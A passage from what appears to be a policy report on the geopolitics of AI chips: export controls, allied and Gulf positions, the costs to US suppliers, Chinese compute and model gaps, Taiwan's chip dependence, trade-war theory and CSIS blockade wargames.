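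The Dutch government wants to protect that income, keep sensitive technology away from China's armed forces, and make its own decisions. These aims conflict when Washington asks for more restrictions. The Netherlands could in theory refuse, but ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines depend on a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could claim authority over them. The government has instead negotiated over which models need a licence and issued the licences itself. This keeps the decisions formally Dutch and leaves some room to keep servicing machines that customers in China already own.

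The Nexperia dispute showed how a country caught between the two powers can be harmed. When the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker, which is based in the Netherlands, Beijing used its control over a packaging plant to disrupt car factories across Europe and beyond. A small country that makes one irreplaceable product still has to buy thousands of others, which leaves it open to this kind of pressure.

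### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want AI to bring in income that will outlast oil. They also sell oil to China and use its telecoms equipment. Since 2023 they have needed American licences for advanced AI chips, and they have used investment and political concessions to get them.

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed firm, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. American cloud companies will run much of the new computing capacity, which reassures Washington but leaves the Gulf states dependent on the United States.

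The Gulf states can bargain because American AI companies need money and electricity. Their position weakened in early 2026, when Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf (Bego, 2026, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*). A buyer who can choose between Texas and Abu Dhabi will now ask for a discount in Abu Dhabi to cover the risk of missile attacks.

### Pax Silica

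In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then. Members promise to coordinate investment and reduce risky dependencies, but the declaration does not require them to adopt any particular export control.

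This makes it easy for allies to join. Japan wants minerals that China can't withhold, and South Korea wants assured access to American technology and customers. Both still earn a great deal in China. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory-chip factories there that need American tools, and in 2025 the US government replaced their open-ended permission to import those tools with one-year approvals. An ally can thus be more exposed to American rules than a country with no chip industry.

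Membership offers little protection from Beijing either. China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military in January 2026, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces. For now the group is most useful for projects that members want anyway, such as new refineries. Cooperation would be harder if Washington asked all members to give up sales to China at once.

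### Preparing for a more divided market

Bego, writing for the London research institute Chatham House, expects current trends to make the AI market more fragmented. Governments are spending more on defence and building closer ties with AI companies, and many want "sovereign" AI that no foreign power can switch off. She adds that a fall in the value of AI companies could shift investment from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones that smaller countries can build or adapt. In her scenario, several political blocs end up with AI systems that may not work together. Customers would have more suppliers to choose from, but a company could lose access to a market because of where it is based.

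She calls these projections speculative and leaves AGI out of them. So far, the evidence on computing power points the other way, since the American share of new AI compute was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022. Her scenario is more plausible for using AI than for developing frontier models, because a government can require hospitals to use a local model long before local companies can match the best American one.

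A more divided market could also be more dangerous. Bego points out that states hesitate to attack systems they depend on themselves. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, aimed at Ukraine, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide and hit Russian-linked companies too. Once countries use separate systems, an attacker has less reason to fear that the damage will spread to its own.

Her advice to companies is to map their dependencies, follow political risks permanently instead of during crises, and arrange their technology so that they can run it separately in each region. She also recommends regular stress tests that model the sudden loss of a market or supplier. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre operator earns $100 million a year, 40% of it from Chinese customers, and has annual costs of $70 million. If it can't get the new American licence, the sum is:

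100 − 40 − 70 = −$10 million a year

If finding new tenants takes nine months, the operator needs about $7.5 million in reserve to survive. It might also sign shorter leases with Chinese customers or ask them for larger deposits.

For a manufacturer, the cost of preparing varies enormously with the part. Imagine a car factory that makes 200,000 cars a year, each with $15 worth of simple chips. Six months' stock costs $1.5 million, and at 10% a year for finance and storage, holding it costs $150,000. One idle week would cost the factory 4,000 cars. With a profit of $3,000 on each, that comes to $12 million, so the stock pays for itself if it prevents a week's stoppage more than once in 80 years:

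12,000,000 ÷ 150,000 = 80

The same approach doesn't work for AI processors. A $100 million reserve would cost $10 million a year to hold at the same rate, and it would lose value quickly as better chips came out. A company that depends on these processors is better off arranging access to a second cloud provider and keeping its software able to run on both. It must then pay engineers to maintain and test two versions, and it may have to give up features that only one provider offers.

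Bego uses the term "sovereignty premium" for the drawbacks of using a politically safer supplier. Customers may pay more, get weaker AI, or face new security flaws while they move to a less mature product. A government may also treat a company's attempt to depend less on its home country as disloyal. Large firms can set up separate subsidiaries and hire staff to manage these problems. A small parts maker usually can't, and may have to give up one of the two markets.

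## What the restrictions have cost and whether they slow China

Export controls can cost American companies billions of dollars and still do little to slow Chinese AI. They can also hurt blacklisted Chinese companies without changing which country builds the better models, because a company that loses its American supplier may find another. Arguments about the controls often confuse these effects. Critics treat lost sales as proof that the policy failed, while supporters treat Huawei's weak chips as proof that it was worth the cost.

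### What American suppliers lost

The most thorough measurement of the American losses is by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that Washington had put on the Entity List or on two smaller lists, one for military buyers and one for buyers whose use of American goods officials could not check. They used a commercial database of business relationships to identify American firms that supplied these organisations, then compared them with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers.

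The share-price data covered 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Crosignani and colleagues used each share's past behaviour to predict how it would have moved anyway. Prices ended up 2.5% below the prediction in the 20 days after a listing, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value:

857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion

The published total of $130 billion is a one-off fall in the companies' market value, not an annual cost.

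Compared with similar firms, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Banks gave them smaller term loans and charged them more interest. But their investment in buildings and equipment held steady, which suggests they expected to recover.

The lost trade did not move to friendlier countries. Suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not gain a significant number of customers in the United States, and the share of their customers in allied Asian countries or Europe did not rise. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from other foreign firms, whose revenue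 rose.

The study may exaggerate the damage to revenue and jobs because Crosignani and colleagues selected cases partly on how badly investors reacted. They left out 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing had not caused the supplier's steepest share-price fall. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included. A bigger limitation is that the share prices and accounts end in 2022, before most of the AI chip controls. Nvidia had other buyers waiting outside China, whereas a supplier of ordinary electronics that loses a Chinese customer has to look for another one.

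Investors in the affected suppliers also bore some of the cost. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper for the same bank, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds holding these suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, and that the fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

So far there is little evidence for the more serious worry, that lost sales will leave American chipmakers with less money for research and so weaken the lead the controls are meant to protect. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of the recent controls on innovation. Companies can keep up their research through a few years of lost revenue, especially if they expect new customers.

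### What a full break would cost

Economic models of hypothetical events produce larger figures. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, models an immediate and complete break between the United States and China in semiconductors. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, a January 2023 paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, models a wider split of the world economy. In April 2025, the head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, gave an estimate for a division into two blocs.

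| Scenario | Estimated loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American chipmakers lose the Chinese market all at once | 24% of US chip research spending ($14 billion), over 80,000 jobs in the chip industry and almost 500,000 in industries that depend on it | ITIF |
| Limited split in world trade, with easy adjustment | 0.2% of world output | IMF staff |
| Severe split in world trade, with costly adjustment | Up to 7% of world output | IMF staff |
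| Split in trade, plus technological decoupling | 8% to 12% of output in some countries | IMF staff |
| World economy divides into two blocs | Nearly 7% of world output in the long run | WTO |

None of these figures is an estimate of what today's controls cost. Chinese companies can still buy most ordinary American chips, and most countries trade with both powers. The IMF figures vary largely because they rest on different assumptions about how easily buyers can find new suppliers, which nobody knows in advance.

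ITIF's result depends on what other countries do and on the link between revenue and research, which the CSIS evidence calls into question. In ITIF's scenario, Taiwanese firms pick up $14 billion of the American firms' lost sales and Japanese firms $12 billion, while mainland Chinese firms get only $9 billion. If Japan and Taiwan also broke with China, American firms would lose less business to them, but China would have fewer foreign suppliers and more reason to build its own industry.

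Meanwhile, trade in AI goods has boomed. These goods rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025, according to WTO figures relayed by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. In the first half of 2026 the value of world goods trade grew by 15%, and AI goods contributed 47% of that growth. Trade in semiconductors and data-centre products grew by 67% in a year, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). Higher prices account for part of the growth in the value of world goods trade, since its volume rose by only 3.5%.

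Trade might have grown faster without the controls, so the boom doesn't refute the models. But it suggests that the restrictions have mainly redirected trade. AI chips are scarce, so one that Nvidia can't sell in Shanghai goes to Texas or Johor and still counts as an export from Taiwan. According to Reuters, the WTO found the same pattern for goods in general, with the United States and China decoupling faster even as the wider split between rival blocs eased. American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025. They made up 9.3% of all American imports that year, down from more than 20% before 2018. Tariffs explain much more of that fall than chip controls do.

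### Chinese companies under restriction

Being put on the Entity List tends to shrink a Chinese company's revenue, workforce and assets, but doesn't usually drive it out of business. Economists disagree about whether the pressure also makes Chinese companies more inventive.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The government first proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18, which created a natural comparison group. Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%, relative to firms that imported the goods dropped from the rule.

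*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that Chinese companies sanctioned under the Entity List did not increase their research spending, either in total or relative to their size. The study matched them with similar unsanctioned Chinese companies, using data from 2015 to 2022.

The two results can both be right. A firm that loses one imported component knows what its engineers need to replace and still has its other suppliers, whereas a listed company may lose many suppliers at once, along with some of the revenue that would have paid for research. Neither study covers the AI chip controls properly, and more patents would not mean that China could make a competitive AI processor.

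### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. By then, smugglers had brought in chips with the same total processing performance as another 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. That puts the country's total at roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, about what Nvidia produces in one month of 2026.

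The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and rests largely on indictments and news reports. Trade statistics help a little. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Official Chinese figures give only a rough idea of the country's AI computing power. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the national total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops, or 788 million trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is about the capacity of 800,000 H100s. The official count probably leaves out many smuggled chips, and it may include older machines that are of little use for large models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because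 coverage is limited and China publishes little about these systems.

Chinese-made chips are easier to compare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. That is a gap of about four to one, but Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average:

- Huawei: 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents

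Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so it is more competitive for answering users' questions than for training. These comparisons use the chips' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

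About a third of Huawei's 2026 output also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it has stockpiled or smuggled. Half of the output uses slower memory instead. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory ban of December 2024 may therefore matter more than the better-known limits on processors.

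### Measuring the lag in models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months. Both estimates used real results, so they differed because of the choice of tests.

CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

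3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek's model, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. To convert the score into a lag in months, CAISI identified the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's. This was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

The same two models tied at 96% on a mathematics contest, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. An average made up mainly of tests that both models have nearly mastered will show almost no gap. This helps explain why Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 6% gap in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), while estimates of the gap in months still showed a substantial lag.

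CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has an interest in the result. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and its figure is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found independently. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the Chinese model was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best recent models.

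The gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to have widened at the end of 2026. On 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Little more than a month earlier the gap was 12 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In that time the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The gap in January was only 4 points, but that figure isn't comparable because the firm has since given more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks.

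China may be losing its price advantage too. In spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A shortage of good chips could explain this change, but so could a burst of American releases that Chinese companies have not yet had time to match.

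### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

A country with a tenth of the computing power does not build models a tenth as good. Suppose leading developers use four times as much compute for training each year, and better methods make each operation three times as productive. Together these make training 12 times as effective each year. A developer that knows the same methods but has a tenth of the compute is then behind by the time the leader takes to grow tenfold:

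log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

The growth rates are illustrative, but the calculation shows how a large ratio can mean only a modest delay. The lag is therefore a poor measure of the controls' effect. If the controls doubled the American advantage from 10:1 to 20:1, the lag would grow by only about three months, which is less than the difference between tests' estimates of it.

National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With that ratio, the same formula gives a lag of six months, close to the lag measured in the tests.

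China also has enough chips for a few very large training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 40% of its peak speed, it would take about 36 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. At 20%, which may be more realistic for Huawei's chips, it would take ten weeks. The chip shortage is more likely to limit the many smaller experiments that come before a big run and companies' ability to serve customers afterwards.

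Followers can also save compute by copying. They read published research, avoid methods that have already failed, and train their models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Ahmed lists an American crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the crackdown works, China's lag could grow even with no change in the supply of chips.

### Slowing China or speeding it up?

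McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls slow China. He calculates that sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. His argument is supported by Chinese developers' preference for Western chips for training. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects that preference to continue because Chinese chips come with unstable and badly documented software. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

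DeepSeek later said that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" can mean either the huge initial run or the much cheaper fine-tuning that follows. Huawei did not specify which in its announcement.

Sales figures give some support to the industry argument that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's AI chip output will roughly triple between 2024, when it shipped 507,000, and 2026. The company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese firms will supply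 half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

However, a rising market share is weak evidence of progress. Suppose China buys nine foreign chips for every Chinese one, and a ban cuts the number of foreign chips from nine to one. The Chinese share rises from 10% to 50%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before and the country gets 80% fewer new chips.

Chipmaking equipment is a better test because Chinese factories kept buying many foreign tools, so Chinese toolmakers had to win business from foreign rivals. Chinese-made equipment rose from 25% of what these factories used in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. Three more Chinese toolmakers have entered the world's top 20 since 2022. Chinese tools are replacing foreign ones, but not yet in the hardest step, extreme ultraviolet lithography. Epoch AI does not expect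 Chinese machines for that step until after 2030.

For 2026, at least, the slowing effect is almost certainly larger. Make the assumption most favourable to the other side, that Huawei would have made no AI chips at all without the controls. China would still have gained more compute by buying just 4% of Nvidia's output than Huawei will produce. If Chinese customers bought 13% of Nvidia's 2026 output, matching their share of its revenue in the year to January 2025, they would get:

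23 million × 0.13 ≈ 3 million H100-equivalents

That is more than three times Huawei's production. Smuggling and renting make up some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

### The missing comparison

Whether the controls will slow China in the 2030s is much less clear, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Economists can compare a blacklisted company with a similar one that Washington left alone, but they have no such comparison for China as a whole.

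Beijing set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for self-sufficiency a year later, well before the main controls, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. Even without American controls, these companies would not necessarily have bought freely, because Beijing might have imposed its own limits once Huawei had more to offer.

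Export controls may have widened the American lead partly by leaving more chips for American buyers. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and until new factories opened, each one sold to Alibaba would have been one fewer for Microsoft or Google. Scarcity may have offset some of this gain by pushing Chinese engineers towards methods that use less compute, but they publish many of those methods, so American laboratories can use them too.

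The November 2026 rule on remote access may offer a partial test of whether the restrictions slow China, because some Chinese developers rent many chips abroad while others mostly use chips at home. If Washington enforces the rule strictly after February 2027, and the models of developers who rented abroad then fall behind the others, the loss of computing power would be the most likely explanation. But the developers who rent abroad are probably richer and more ambitious, and they could take over domestic chips that weaker rivals now use, which would shift the shortage to companies the rule did not directly affect.

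## Taiwan, chip dependence and the incentives for war

American AI developers now depend on Taiwan's best chip factories more than Chinese developers do, largely because the US government has kept Chinese companies from buying the AI chips those factories make. According to Riaz and Amin's *The Limitations of Liberal Interdependence in Strategic Technologies* (2026), the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips below 7 nanometres. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged on the island. China claims Taiwan as a province and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it.

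### Imported fuel and foreign parts

Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. According to the Taipei Times (2026), natural gas generates about 43% of its electricity and coal about 35%. Both arrive by ship. Gas is the weakest point because it travels as a very cold liquid that is expensive to store. Early in 2026 Taiwan held enough gas for 10 or 11 days, while its coal would last about seven weeks. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Taiwan's three gas terminals and its main coal port are on the west coast, close to China.

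If a blockade kept all ships from reaching Taiwan, electricity production would fall to about 20% of normal in the ninth week, when the coal ran out. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a presentation of blockade wargames, describes this as enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. Chip factories would probably be in trouble much sooner, because TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity, an advanced chip takes about three months to make, and a brief power cut can ruin the silicon wafers being processed. CSIS researchers expect that the government would have to choose within weeks between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers, according to Fox News.

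TSMC's best production lines rely on suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, as *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out, so an occupying army would have trouble keeping them running. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Even if that failed, the chemicals would run out and the machines would break down without foreign spare parts. China would have a better chance of running the older lines, because its own toolmakers can already supply much of what they need.

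### The silicon shield

According to the "silicon shield" argument, Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because China and the United States would both suffer from losing its chips. China would hesitate to attack a supplier that its own electronics industry needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

This is a version of the older idea that trade prevents war by making it more expensive. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024), an article in the journal World Politics, names economic interdependence as one major reason East Asia has had no war between states since 1979, despite China's rise and several territorial disputes. This is hard to prove, as the article acknowledges. American alliances and nuclear weapons could explain much of the peace.

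Pham and Scholten argue that, contrary to the usual account, whether trade deters war depends more on the kind of goods than on the volume of trade. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large trade with Europe, and it could expect to use any gas fields and farmland it captured. TSMC's factories would likewise be worth capturing if they could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, but their dependence on other countries removes that reward. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields, because no single supplier provides the protection.

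Pham and Scholten find that trade still deters military conflict when it runs through suppliers nobody can replace. This finding is hard to apply to Taiwan because China regards the island as its own territory. They also accept that the deterrent works best against a full invasion. A blockade or a campaign of harassment would put less of China's trade at risk, at least at first.

### Reasons to doubt the shield

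Some people do see Taiwan's chip plants as a prize. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) recounts that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should invade Taiwan and take the plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. One economist's remark is poor evidence of government policy, and an invader would have trouble getting the foreign parts the plants need. But leaders sometimes start wars on bad information, and the plan would become less foolish if Chinese toolmakers could replace more of the foreign equipment.

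Each side might also want to keep the factories from the other. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, to show Beijing it had nothing to gain. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States would not let the plants fall into Chinese hands. Such threats may deter an invasion, but they also give the Taiwanese reason to think that their protector might destroy their most important industry.

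The chip controls are part of China's motive for cutting off Taiwan's chip exports. A blockade would stop most new Nvidia chips while Huawei's suppliers on the mainland kept working, so American AI would lose far more than Chinese AI. But Chinese factories also put huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and computers. Epoch AI, counting these as well as AI chips, estimates that China is more exposed to chip shortages than the United States. A blockade could therefore improve China's relative position in AI while badly damaging its economy, which would be worthwhile for Beijing only if it cared a great deal about the AI balance.

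The third objection is that chips are secondary for Beijing. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and China shelled islands under Taiwanese control in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and it does not mention industry. This is the most convincing of the three objections. If Beijing's aims are political, the factories would not be the reason for a war, and they could not guarantee peace. They would make a war more damaging, which could still be decisive for a government that is undecided.

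### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether dependence on trade makes a state peaceful. Liberals argue that a state with profitable trade has too much to lose from war. Realists argue that a state that needs foreign oil or metals will worry about losing them and may fight to control their source. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that either can be right, depending on whether the state's leaders expect the trade to continue.

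Copeland developed the theory because trade levels alone don't explain the world wars well. European trade was at a record high before 1914. Germany and Japan depended more on foreign goods in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, but turned to war only in the later period, when they expected to be shut out of markets and cut off from raw materials. In his account, Soviet leaders became more cooperative in the early 1970s and late 1980s partly because they expected more trade with the West.

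Copeland defines dependence as both what a state gains from trade and how far below its original position it would fall if the trade stopped. In his example, a country produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it, a gain of 10. After the country has built its factories around imported fuel, an embargo reduces output to 85, which is 15 below where it started.

With larger numbers in the same proportion, suppose trade is worth 100 to a state and a cut-off would cost it 150. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, the expected value of peaceful dependence is:

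100*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

- At *p* = 0.9: 90 − 15 = 75
- At *p* = 0.6: 60 − 60 = 0
- At *p* = 0.5: 50 − 75 = −25

The state's trade is the same in all three cases. Its dependence turns from an asset into a liability only because its leaders' expectations about the future change.

The state may still choose peace when the result is negative, because war may be worse. If its leaders value war at −60, they still prefer peace at −25. They would prefer war only if the chance of continued trade fell below 36%, the point at which peace is also worth −60.

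The value of war depends heavily on what fighting would do to the supply. In an extension of Copeland's framework, a war that secures the supply for good gains the attacker the full 100 minus the cost of fighting. Japan hoped in 1941 that conquest would secure the oil of Southeast Asia in this way. An invasion of Taiwan would more likely stop the supply of chips. The attacker would then suffer the loss of 150 itself, and only a large political gain could make up for it.

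| Effect of war on the supply | War is the better choice if | Continued trade 90% likely | Continued trade 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secures it | Fighting costs less than | 25 | 125 |
| Secures it, for a state half as dependent | Fighting costs less than | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Ends it | Political gain minus the cost of fighting exceeds | 225 | 125 |
| Ends it, for a state half as dependent | Political gain minus the cost of fighting exceeds | 112.5 | 62.5 |

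Pessimism about trade makes war more attractive, whether the war would capture a supply or destroy it. Self-sufficiency reduces a state's need for the supply, which makes a war to capture it less worthwhile but a war that would destroy it easier to bear. A war over Taiwan would be much more likely to destroy the supply of advanced chips than to capture it, so greater Chinese self-sufficiency probably weakens the restraint on Beijing.

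The restraint would also be weaker if trade continued during a war. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* describes how enemies often keep trading. Ukraine did not formally restrict its trade with Russia in the initial chaos of the 2022 invasion. The United States and its allies would almost certainly stop selling chipmaking tools to China if it went to war over Taiwan, but they might keep buying medicines or minerals that they couldn't replace.

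Copeland's historical evidence is weaker than his logic. His 2015 book examines 40 cases of crisis and war among the great powers between 1790 and 1991, and he finds support for his theory in 86.7% of those he counts. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that every case was a crisis or war or led up to one. The book leaves out calm relationships, such as that between the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. Without such cases, it is hard to know how often leaders grow pessimistic about trade without resorting to violence.

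Fordham also criticises Copeland for giving domestic politics almost no role. Assassinations and other pressures had removed moderates from Japan's leadership before 1941, and other leaders might have responded differently to the oil embargo. The effect of a chip embargo on China would likewise depend on who was in charge and what they were willing to risk.

### Whether chip controls make Beijing more pessimistic

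Copeland applied his theory to Taiwan in August 2022. He compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil, and warned that Beijing might decide to take the island if it expected Washington to cut off its chip supply. He advised the Biden administration to promise China continued access to the chips, even if China could not get the Dutch machines used to make them. Six weeks later, Washington issued its first broad controls on AI chips.

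China has not attacked in the four years since. This counts against reading the theory as saying that war is certain, but Copeland predicts only a higher risk of war. The controls also did not restrict most of China's chip trade. Riaz and Amin put its chip imports at more than $400 billion. Another weakness in the comparison with 1941 is that Japan's leaders had a deadline, because their navy would have run out of fuel within about two years. A shortage of AI chips slows Chinese developers down, but it does not stop warships or close most factories.

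US export controls have probably made Beijing expect less access to the best chips, without convincing it that it will lose the rest. Washington has repeatedly reversed its decisions on chip sales, so Beijing can't rely on American supply, but it also has no reason to think that sales will end permanently. China's efforts to keep its companies from buying Nvidia chips suggest that it has chosen to become less dependent on American chips despite the drawbacks.

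Pham and Scholten regard this as the main danger. They argue that by forcing China to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime, the United States gives up a threat that would have deterred an attack. They recommend narrow controls that cover technology with direct military uses and have expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland similarly warns in his later work that an all-out effort to contain China economically could push it towards conflict over Taiwan.

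The disagreement with supporters of the controls is partly about timing. Pham and Scholten assume that the risk of war is spread over many years, which makes a long-lasting deterrent worth protecting. Someone who expects the danger to peak by 2030 might reasonably prefer to keep China's armed forces short of AI chips now. China is still years away from self-sufficiency in the most advanced chips, so most of the damage to deterrence, if there is any, has yet to come.

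### Twenty-six blockade wargames

Blockade gets less attention than invasion, but Taiwan's shortage of fuel makes it an obvious way to put pressure on the island. *Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025) describes 26 wargames run for CSIS and set in 2028. Every game starts with China declaring a zone around Taiwan and ordering merchant ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection, which Taiwan resists.

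The researchers gave each side four levels of force:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board ships without opening fire | Taiwan uses force only in and near its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that have boarded or attacked ships |
| 3 | Open attacks on ships and their escorts at sea | American forces join the fight inside the zone |
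| 4 | Attacks on Taiwan, American forces and possibly Japan | American strikes outside the zone, including on mainland China |

In 21 games, the researchers fixed both levels of violence in advance to see the effect of each combination. In the other five, the players could raise or lower the violence. For each week of a game, the researchers worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply and economy. The players then made their decisions for the next week. Games lasted up to 20 weeks.

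In wargames, Taiwan could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and militia on its own, but not one by submarines and mines, which sank 40% of the ships bound for the island even when Taiwan made its greatest effort and the United States sent ammunition. American forces could usually get enough convoys through, but with heavy losses. In one game where both sides fought at level 3, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering. Taiwan and the United States lost over a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

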